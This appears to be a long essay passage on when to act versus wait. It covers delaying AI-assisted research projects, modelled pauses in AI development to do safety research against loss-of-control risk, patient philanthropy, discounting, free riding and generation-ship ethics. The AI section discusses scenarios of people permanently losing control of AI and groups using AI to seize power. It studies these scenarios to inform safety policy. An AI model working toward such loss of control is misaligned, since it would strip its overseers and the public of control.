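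The researcher then considered whether each of five papers from 2024 should have been put off. A paper on how to steal part of a commercial language model was well timed, because a security flaw does harm for as long as nobody knows about it. A survey of open problems and a study of how models refuse requests were also well timed, since other people quickly built on them. A fourth paper described a contest between attackers and defenders of language models. Most of the work had gone into building the platform, and the models in the contest were soon out of date, so running it in 2026 would have taken less work and been more useful. The last paper tested whether AI forecasters give consistent answers. It ran to 56 pages when good AI forecasters barely existed, and the researcher thought 15 quickly written pages might have been enough.

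By this count, two of the five papers were mistimed, though the researcher summarized the result as half. The audit acknowledges its main weakness, which Mollick's story shares. The researcher became better at research by writing all five papers, including the two that could have waited.

Some kinds of work, on this advice, should go ahead at once:

- security research that loses its value with delay
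- work that removes an obstacle for other researchers
- projects that teach skills AI won't soon make obsolete
- studies of current systems that bear on a live technical or political debate
- demonstrations meant to draw other people into a new line of research, because ideas take time to spread

One could add to this the first stage of almost any project, which often shows whether the rest is worth doing, as Metcalfe's first two computers did.

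### Finishing sooner or working less

Whether the advice to wait is right depends on what the person wants. If coding time halves every year, waiting brings an earlier finish only for projects with more than about 17 months of coding, and few research papers need that much. Only work that AI speeds up counts towards this threshold. A two-year project that is half coding and half interviews has only 12 months of coding, so someone who wants the result early should start now.

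But delay saves labour on projects of any length. After two years, the same coding takes a quarter of the time. The table shows the labour and finishing date for projects of different sizes, assuming each project keeps the tools it started with.

| Coding time with today's tools | Start now | Start in one year | Start in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months' work, done in month 6 | 3 months' work, done in month 15 | 1.5 months' work, done in month 25.5 |
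| 12 months | 12 months' work, done in month 12 | 6 months' work, done in month 18 | 3 months' work, done in month 27 |
| 24 months | 24 months' work, done in month 24 | 12 months' work, done in month 24 | 6 months' work, done in month 30 |
| 48 months | 48 months' work, done in month 48 | 24 months' work, done in month 36 | 12 months' work, done in month 36 |

For the 12-month project, a two-year delay saves nine months of work but delivers the result 15 months later. That may be a good choice for someone with many ideas to work on and no deadline, but a very bad one if other people need the result next spring.

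Saving labour by waiting is most useful to people who have other work to do in the meantime. Suppose a researcher has two projects that would each take a year, one of coding and one of interviews that AI doesn't speed up. Doing the coding first means both are done after 24 months. Doing the interviews first means both are done after 18, because better AI has by then cut the coding to six months. The researcher saves this time without ever being idle, even though the coding project is well below the 17-month threshold. For people with more ideas than time, this way of ordering projects is probably the most useful lesson of the wait calculation.

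A reader of Mollick's post objected that AI projects differ from starships. When a new model comes out, a team with a project already under way can switch to it and keep its understanding of the problem, its data and its tests. The reader thought teams should be ready for progress as it arrives.

This reply is correct when the goal is an early result. With free upgrades, a project with 24 months of coding takes about 15 months if it starts today. If it had to keep the tools it started with, the earliest it could finish would be 23 months from now, after waiting almost six months to start. But starting today still takes 15 months of work, compared with six if the project starts in two years, so people who want to save labour still have a reason to wait. Doing the interviews first also still helps, though free upgrades reduce the advantage from six months to four.

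Upgrading earlier work usually takes some effort. A team can ask a better model to improve its old code, but it can't do the same with a year of measurements taken on a model that nobody uses any more. The contest paper had this problem because its results depended on how capable the models were, so updating them would require running the contest again.

All these figures are based on coding time halving every year, which the researcher offered only as a reasonable guess. If it fell by 30 per cent a year, the threshold would be about 34 months, and if it fell by 75 per cent a year, the threshold would be under nine months.

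The closest regular measurement comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures the length of a software task by the time a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which AI agents working on their own succeed half the time. According to Globaia, a website that charts METR's data, this length had been doubling every 129 days as of April 2026, or growing about sevenfold a year.

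That rate measures something different from the researcher's guess, though it seems much faster. If AI agents can handle tasks seven times as long, a programmer doesn't necessarily finish in a seventh of the time, because someone still has to describe the task, check the result and deal with the half of cases where the agent fails. The work a project requires could also drop suddenly instead of by a steady percentage. At 129 days per doubling, it takes about two years to get from tasks worth a week of skilled work to tasks worth a year. A person with a year-long project might save little work for most of that time, then find that an agent could do nearly all of it. The measurement suggests that the yearly halving isn't wildly optimistic, but it can't confirm it.

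### Problems that arrive before the help

The same reasoning applies to much larger problems. If AI will soon be far better than people at research, perhaps people should concentrate on making it safe and leave everything else to it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, for example, the candidates that chemists find by hand today will matter only until then. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology for later, since AI will probably be able to help manage it by the time it arrives.

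Their paper predicts that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Many problems would then arrive in quick succession, some of them before AI was good enough to solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. More capable AI would come too late to restore the balance of power, because that group would control it. For such problems, the rate at which tools improve hardly matters, because even a very capable tool is no use if it appears a year after the problem does.

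In other cases, the chance to prevent a problem comes long before the problem does. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and an early norm can last, as the main treaty on outer space has for almost 60 years. Some work also takes a long time however good the tools are. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and officials who will have to make quick decisions about AI need to learn about it beforehand. Faster research doesn't shorten any of these by much, so N stays the same while people wait.

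MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. They could therefore agree now to share, whereas a country that had already won would have no reason to. But a winner with no reason to share would also have no reason to keep an earlier promise, so an early agreement is worth having only if something can enforce it later. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging, and hope that AI itself could help.

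Acting early can also make it possible to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, either for the time being or without wide approval. The first to arrive at other star systems might hold them indefinitely, so a temporary ban would give people time to decide, with AI's help, how to share them. Countries would need an agreement because each might gain by going early, whereas each of Kennedy's would-be voyagers does best by waiting for the right date.

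Nobody can be sure that progress will speed up as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. They answer that much of the preparation takes few resources, and that by the time the evidence is certain it will be too late to prepare. This argument is convincing for training officials or drafting treaties, but less so for their suggestion of starting the period of rapid progress earlier to make it less abrupt, which would be hard to reverse if it turned out badly.

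### When to do safety research

AI safety research is the hardest case because better AI would make the research easier but would also be the source of the danger. One person responded to the 2025 advice on delaying projects by arguing that the best time for safety work would be just before AI became too strong to control, so people should prepare for a final sprint. The same person worried about mistiming the sprint.

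Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns this into a calculation, using a model in which an AI company divides its computing among serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. If development runs at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*.

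The danger in each month is a hazard rate that rises with the capability of the models. The sum of these rates over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.386. Each month of safety research at the usual level adds knowledge that cuts the hazard in every later month by 8.3 per cent. Gan chose this figure to match another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a strict safety regime would lower the risk to about 40 per cent.

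Suppose the company stops making its models more capable for a month, continues its safety research and then carries on as before. The hazard this saves is

mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still to come and w is the hazard of keeping the current models in use for another month. At the start of the period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause saves about 0.117. The saving shrinks as development goes on, because there is less hazard ahead to protect against and the models in use are more dangerous. After about 16 months a pause does more harm than good.

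This favours an early pause, but it assumes that a month of safety research achieves as much at the start as at the end. Gan therefore tested cases in which the productivity of safety research triples as AI improves, and in which half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to the last ones. In each case the company pauses for 12 months and moves its computing from capability to safety.

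| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

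If early knowledge lasts, the company has no reason to wait, even if research productivity triples. A year's pause at the start removes almost nine tenths of the later hazard, so a more productive pause could remove little more. Waiting is clearly better only when research gets more productive and early knowledge also loses value. In that case the best wait is about nine months, but it gains only three percentage points over starting at once.

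These dates don't depend on the 75 per cent figure, which many people consider far too high. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent. A lower risk reduces the benefit of pausing at every date in the same proportion, so the best date stays the same.

A legal limit on the monthly hazard can change when a pause should start. A pause that starts after the hazard has exceeded the limit can't undo the breach, which favours starting early. But an early pause may leave the final models too dangerous if much of the knowledge gained has lost its value by then. In the bottom row of the table, with a limit of 0.15 a month, the hazard stays within the limit throughout only if the pause starts between months 13.5 and 15.8.

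Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a strict limit on the hazard and a delay of no more than a year, which is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up. The limit is 0.049 a month, and without safety research the final models would exceed it 57-fold. If safety research is as productive as Gan estimates, cutting the hazard to the limit would take at least 17.2 months, even with all the company's computing. Development at full speed takes 18 months, so a year's delay would allow 30 months in total. The regulator could therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan estimates.

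One plan that comes close to this minimum is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then develop the models along the original path, a year late. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so by then it has quadrupled. Capability research needs only an eighth of it, compared with half at the start, and the rest can go to safety. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as estimated. At 69 per cent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent.

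Waiting a year loses little in this plan because Gan assumes that computing power will grow at the same rate whatever the company does. That is doubtful, because customers get nothing until month 30, and it isn't obvious why investors would keep doubling the computing power of a company with nothing to sell. The plan could still work without that growth. In a version of the model where all the danger comes from having powerful models in use, the plan requires safety research to be 3 per cent more productive than the theoretical minimum if computing power keeps doubling every six months, and 17 per cent more if it doesn't grow at all.

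Slowing AI development without doing useful safety research can increase the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research so that development took 30 months instead of 18 would raise the risk by 5.4 points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), also favours early work. It considers safety research that uses computing power taken from customers and leaves the pace of development unchanged. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger to come, and customers lose less by giving up computing power while models are still weak, so the company should devote more of it to safety at first. In the main scenario, this cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent.

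The case for an early start depends heavily on the assumption, made in both papers, that safety research progresses according to its share of computing, not the amount it uses. On the full-speed path, capability research becomes 28 times as fast over the 18 months because of more computing and better AI. Safety research at its usual share becomes at most three times as productive, even in the case most favourable to waiting. If AI sped up both kinds of research equally, a month of safety work near the end could achieve far more than one at the start. According to the companion paper, a fast enough rise in productivity would overturn its advice to start early, but nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger at any stage.

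## What is owed to those who bear the cost of waiting

When a research group delays its own simulation, only the group loses by the delay, so picking a bad starting date is a mistake but wrongs nobody. When a health service delays buying a treatment until the price falls, its patients are harmed, and some of them will die before then. Making them wait may be wrong even if it does the most good overall.

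### Gains to some people, losses to others

Suppose a clinic has a million dollars and a thousand patients who will die within a year without a treatment that costs $1,000 per patient. In five years the treatment will cost $500, and two thousand new patients will need it. Ignoring interest, the clinic can save a thousand people now or two thousand later, but if it waits, all of today's patients will die.

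A man who puts off a knee operation for two years to get a better one has more pain now and less later, and can judge whether the exchange suits him. The clinic's patients get nothing in exchange for waiting. The writer Julian Sanchez traces the appeal of John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off to a similar thought, that because each person has only one life, it is unreasonable to ask the worst off to give up improvements so that people already better off can gain more. But the clinic's future patients will be just as badly off and also have only one life each, so this thought doesn't settle the clinic's decision.

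Waiting is easier to defend if people would have agreed to it beforehand. Before knowing when they would fall ill, each of the clinic's three thousand patients would have had twice the chance of survival under a policy of waiting. But today's patients know when they fell ill, and they never agreed to the policy. The defence works better for a health service that announces its rule in advance than for one that adopts it when patients are already ill.

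Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, sets out the case for delaying aid in five premises:

- Future lives count just as much as present ones.
- For the foreseeable future, there will be people in poor countries whom donors could save.
- The real cost of saving a life will fall.
- Donors can make their money grow in the meantime.
- Delay often benefits the donor too.

The first two premises, with either the third or the fourth, imply that the same donation will save more people if it is made later. The fifth also makes delay tempting. A donor with a million dollars could buy a mansion that is likely to rise in value, live in it for 30 years and leave the proceeds to charity.

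Moller wants to explain the argument rather than vindicate it, but he points out that people who reject consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, can't easily avoid its conclusion. Someone who accepts only a duty to help strangers when it requires little sacrifice still has reason to give a fixed sum where it helps most, unless she owes present strangers something she doesn't owe future ones.

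Whether waiting helps depends on why costs fall, as AIDS treatment shows. In 2000, a year of combination therapy cost more than $10,000 per patient. Early in 2001, the Indian drugmaker Cipla offered it for $350, so a donor who had waited could have treated about thirty times as many people. But pressure from people who wanted treatment immediately helped bring the price down, and it might have stayed high if everyone had waited.

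Saving people now can also make their children's generation healthier and richer. Moller accepts that this makes delay more harmful, but considers the effect uncertain and not necessarily large enough to outweigh the benefits of waiting.

He denies that only a callous person would sit in a mansion while others starve, arguing that people may leave one drowning man to save two others down the road. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two down the road are already drowning and the rescuer can go straight to them, whereas the donor relies on a will, an executor and a forecast. The donor also enjoys a mansion in the meantime, while the rescuer gets no such benefit. A donor who benefits from waiting has a motive to believe the other premises, and so needs better evidence for them than someone who gains nothing.

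### Giving now or later

Patient philanthropy means investing money for decades or even centuries before giving it away. The economist Philip Trammell is its best-known advocate and helped develop the Patient Philanthropy Fund. According to Inside Philanthropy (2021), the fund started with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and aimed to raise $100 million. Trammell said the fund would do the most good if need rose sharply or other funding fell.

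*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* explains that interest rates are partly a product of investors' impatience, their preference for having things sooner simply because it is sooner. This is an argument for giving later, because a donor who cares equally about welfare at every date can collect the interest without minding the wait.

Bouchard (2025) objects in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that the recipients could earn the investment returns themselves. If a donor gives poor people $10 billion today and they invest it at 7 per cent a year, they or their heirs will have $8.68 trillion in a century. A foundation that invested the money for them at the same rate would end up with the same amount, but the recipients would not have been free to spend it on food or medicine in the meantime.

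Trammell replied that his argument relies on recipients being impatient, or caring less about their descendants than about themselves. He thinks donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than the recipients would like. Bouchard's objection is convincing when the same people would receive the money whether the donor gives now or later. It is less convincing when waiting would benefit their great-grandchildren, who have no say in how the family spends money it receives now. But a donor who withholds money for the great-grandchildren's sake overrules living people about their own families, and needs a stronger justification than a high rate of return.

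Bouchard also objects that saving a life may become more expensive. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million people today. If the poorest countries are as rich in a century as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save only 1.16 million. In this example, the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5 per cent a year, slightly faster than the money grows. Moller expects the cost to fall because medicines and transport get cheaper. He may be right about each treatment, but once a charity has vaccinated everyone, saving the next life will take something more expensive. Trammell pointed out that his case doesn't depend on waiting exactly a hundred years, so a shorter delay might still beat giving now.

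Funds can also fail. If a fund has a 2 per cent chance each year of collapsing, losing its purpose or being seized by a government, it has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. At 7 per cent growth, the expected sum is still 115 times the original, but it is very likely that nobody will receive anything. A donor may reasonably refuse that gamble, as Moller allows. Even if the fund survives, the opportunity to do good with it can disappear. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'* mentions that humanity might destroy itself first, or become so rich that philanthropy can do little good.

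A donor's best plan also depends on other donors. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, begins with someone who is spending a fund alone. The best share to spend each year is

(rγ − r + δ)/γ

where r is the interest rate, δ is the spender's discount rate and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value. If γ is 2, doubling the spending cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter. At 5 per cent interest, a donor who discounts at 5 per cent should then spend 5 per cent of the fund each year, and one who doesn't discount should spend 2.5 per cent. If γ is 1, the donor who doesn't discount has no best plan, as with the trust that can always do more good later.

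When a patient donor and an impatient one support the same cause, the difference in when they spend becomes extreme. The impatient donor already spends more on the early years than the patient one would like, so the patient donor spends nothing until the impatient one has finished. The impatient donor can spend even faster because the patient one will pay for the later years.

This matters for laws that force charities to spend. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, and in 2021 two senators proposed requirements for donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for future giving. Trammell finds that if impatient donors control most of a cause's money, an unusually patient donor would, by their own standards, find a minimum payout almost as bad as losing the whole fund. But the public helped to build these funds through tax relief,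 and Galle (2016) complains in *Pay It Forward?* that charitable institutions hold about $1 trillion and spend a tiny fraction of it each year while urgent needs go unmet. Some donors choose to spend faster. Bill Gates plans to give away 99 per cent of his wealth and close his foundation within 20 years, as Davies discusses in *The Gates Foundation and timescales for philanthropy*.

### What to do early and what to leave

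People who donate their time face the same choice. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) considers work to prevent human extinction and comparable catastrophes. He argues that people foresee distant dangers poorly, so someone who spends a decade on one may find out later that it was the wrong danger, or that others would have dealt with it anyway. This favours leaving research on a specific danger until that danger is closer.

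Other work is worth more when people do it early. The sooner someone discovers that a whole movement is heading in the wrong direction, the more good the discovery does. Training is useful for more years if it comes at the start of a career, and an hour of recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Research that must be done in many successive stages also needs an early start, although Ord is least sure how much this matters.

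Ord suggests that doing specific research too early could plausibly cut its value to less than a tenth, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These figures are his judgements, and they depend on how far away the danger is. He relied on surveys in which AI experts' median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050.

He later added a counterargument from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra year of work will matter more. For example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger arrives after ten person-years of work and a 95 per cent chance that it arrives after a thousand, and that the value of an extra person-year is inversely proportional to the total. A person-year done now is then worth about six times as much as one done after the early date has passed, because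 only the first can help if the danger comes early. That could cancel most of the tenfold penalty for working too soon.

### Whether future people count for less

Many people reject Moller's first premise, at least in practice. If welfare counts for 5 per cent less each year simply because it comes later, one death today matters as much as about 130 deaths in a century. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey called this kind of discounting ethically indefensible. Trammell cites a survey of 377 donors and others in the effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. Forty-four per cent chose a discount rate of zero, and 10 per cent chose 5 per cent or more.

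Other reasons for discounting don't imply that future people matter less. Future people may be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them, or they may never exist. The economist Tyler Cowen considers the argument that risk grows the further we look into the future. He also warns that people who choose on behalf of all future generations often choose selfishly, and that politicians often look no further than the next election.

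The main argument for discounting welfare itself is that treating present and future people equally demands too much. Without discounting, any sacrifice today, however large, would be worth making for a tiny benefit that lasted forever. But as Moller notes, anyone who gives present lives priority will find it harder to explain why we shouldn't use up scarce resources. The premise that future lives count equally supports both delaying aid and cutting emissions early, so a person can't consistently accept it for climate policy and reject it for famine relief.

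We can favour today's patients without valuing anyone's life less, because only people alive now can help them. The clinic's future patients may also get help from people alive in five years, who will probably be richer. This argument fails if those people don't help, and the Patient Philanthropy Fund is partly intended for times when other funding is short.

### Whether it is wrong to let others go first

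People who wait for a cheaper solar panel benefit from what earlier buyers spent. Whether this is unfair free riding depends on what they owe those buyers.

Cullity (1995), in *Moral free riding*, examines when it is unfair not to pay for goods that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as knowledge of how to make something cheaply. More controversially, he argues that not paying can be unfair even if the person never chose to accept the benefit. Robert Nozick had argued the opposite in 1974, using the example of neighbours who take turns running a public entertainment system. He thought that someone who had enjoyed listening didn't therefore owe them a day's work. Anyone who buys a cheap solar panel has chosen to accept the benefit of such knowledge, so they can't use Nozick's defence.

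Under Cullity's (2023) test, someone may be acting unfairly if they have no adequate answer to the question "Why aren’t you joining in on the same terms as everyone else?"

Many people who wait are following a rule that everyone could follow. Under the purchase rule described earlier, those with the most to gain from a machine buy early and the rest wait for a lower price. Both groups apply the same rule, and the machines would still sell if everyone did. But if everyone waited for other people to pay to bring the price down, it might never fall.

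Early buyers also rarely make a sacrifice. They want the machine and get years of use from it, so nobody who buys later has broken a shared agreement. This is a good reason to think people have no general duty to buy early, but it applies less well when people pay extra to make a technology cheap. German households paid a surcharge on their electricity bills to support solar power when panels were still expensive, and the whole world now buys cheaper panels. A poor country that waited can answer Cullity's question by saying it couldn't afford the extra expense. A rich country would need a different answer, such as that it was paying to develop something else.

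### Whether one purchase makes a difference

A single buyer might answer that joining in would achieve nothing. In the earlier example, where the world has made a million devices, one more purchase would lower the $2,000 price by only about 0.06 cents.

Derek Parfit considered effects of this size in 1984. In his example, which *What Is the Point of Helping?* retells, many people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which will carry it to an equal number of wounded men in a desert. If there are ten thousand of each, one pint gives each man about one extra drop. No man would notice the difference, but if everyone keeps their pint because of this, the men stay thirsty. Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to ignore tiny effects on many people, or to judge an act only by its separate effects when it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. One extra device similarly saves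 each later buyer a tiny amount, but the savings add up across all of them.

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) instead considers a chicken farm that changes its output only when sales change by a large number, N. One extra sale probably changes nothing, but it has a 1 in N chance of changing output by N chickens, so its expected effect is still one chicken, as *consequentialism and individual impact* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2011) explains. Prices can work the same way. If a manufacturer changes its price only in whole dollars, a saving of 0.06 cents becomes a 6 in 10,000 chance of a one-dollar cut.

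Kagan thinks that cases where no single act seems to make a difference must also contain thresholds, since otherwise the acts couldn't add up to anything. Julia Nefsky replied that this doesn't follow. Removing grains from a heap one at a time eventually leaves something that isn't a heap, though perhaps no single removal makes the difference, and thirst may be similar. Her objection is serious for thirst or pain, but it hardly applies to prices, which have exact values.

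Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts that thresholds exist but denies that each purchase has an average chance of reaching one. Stocks and waste in supply chains absorb small changes, and a buyer may have good reason to think the nearest threshold is far away. According to Philosophy, et cetera (2020), the point is theoretically interesting but probably doesn't apply much in practice.

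How much one purchase adds to expected capacity depends on how well buyers can predict total sales. Suppose a factory adds capacity for 10,000 more machines each time sales pass another multiple of 10,000, and buyers expect sales to end exactly halfway between two of these thresholds. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 machines, an extra purchase adds about a thirty-thousandth of a machine to expected capacity. If the standard deviation is 5,000, it adds 0.99 of a machine. Few customers know a manufacturer's sales and thresholds well enough to make the more accurate forecast, so Kagan's estimate is usually the better guide.

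In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky replies to people who think their contribution is pointless. She argues that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it, provided the result might fail because too few people act that way. On this view, a buyer has more reason to support a struggling new technology than one with millions of customers, which will survive anyway.

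### Decisions that bind people not yet born

Kennedy thought that people might volunteer even for a starship that later ships would overtake, but nobody can volunteer on behalf of their descendants. In *Human Enhancement and Reproductive Ethics on Generation Ships*, Umbrello and Balistreri describe a generation ship as one on which people are born, live and die long before arrival.

*Would it be immoral to send out a generation starship?* (2016) objects that such a project locks the next generation into a way of life it had no say in. Most of the children born aboard must become the next crew, so they have little choice of work. People aboard may also not be free to decide how many children to have. Centauri Dreams' *Generation Ships and their Consequences* (2025) raises this worry about Chrysalis, a recent generation ship design.

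Children born aboard a worldship don't choose where they are born, but neither do children on Earth. Those born aboard would not have existed if the ship had never launched, so it is hard to say that the launch made them worse off. But people can exploit someone without making them worse off. *Worldship Ethics* (Schwartz 2018) argues that nobody should launch a worldship unless those born aboard will be free to choose their education, their work and whether to have children.

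Waiting reduces the number of people a launch commits to life aboard a ship. By Kennedy's figures, a ship that left for Barnard's Star today would travel for 12,000 years, or about 480 generations. One that left on his best date, 635 years from now, would take 145 years, or about six generations. If speeds continued to double every century, a ship that left after about 823 years would take only 40, so most of its original crew could live to see the planet. It would arrive about 80 years later than a ship that left on the best date, but that delay seems worth accepting to spare several generations a life in transit.

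A wait of 823 years leaves the launch to people who will have the same reason to put it off. Rawls thought that each generation should save for later ones at the rate it would want earlier generations to have followed. Applied to the ship, this requires people alive now to do part of the work, though not to launch, because the speed of ships won't keep doubling unless somebody improves them. On Kennedy's trend, each generation of 25 years has to leave the next with ships about 19 per cent faster. If one generation makes no progress and the next resumes at the old rate, the best departure date will be 25 years later.
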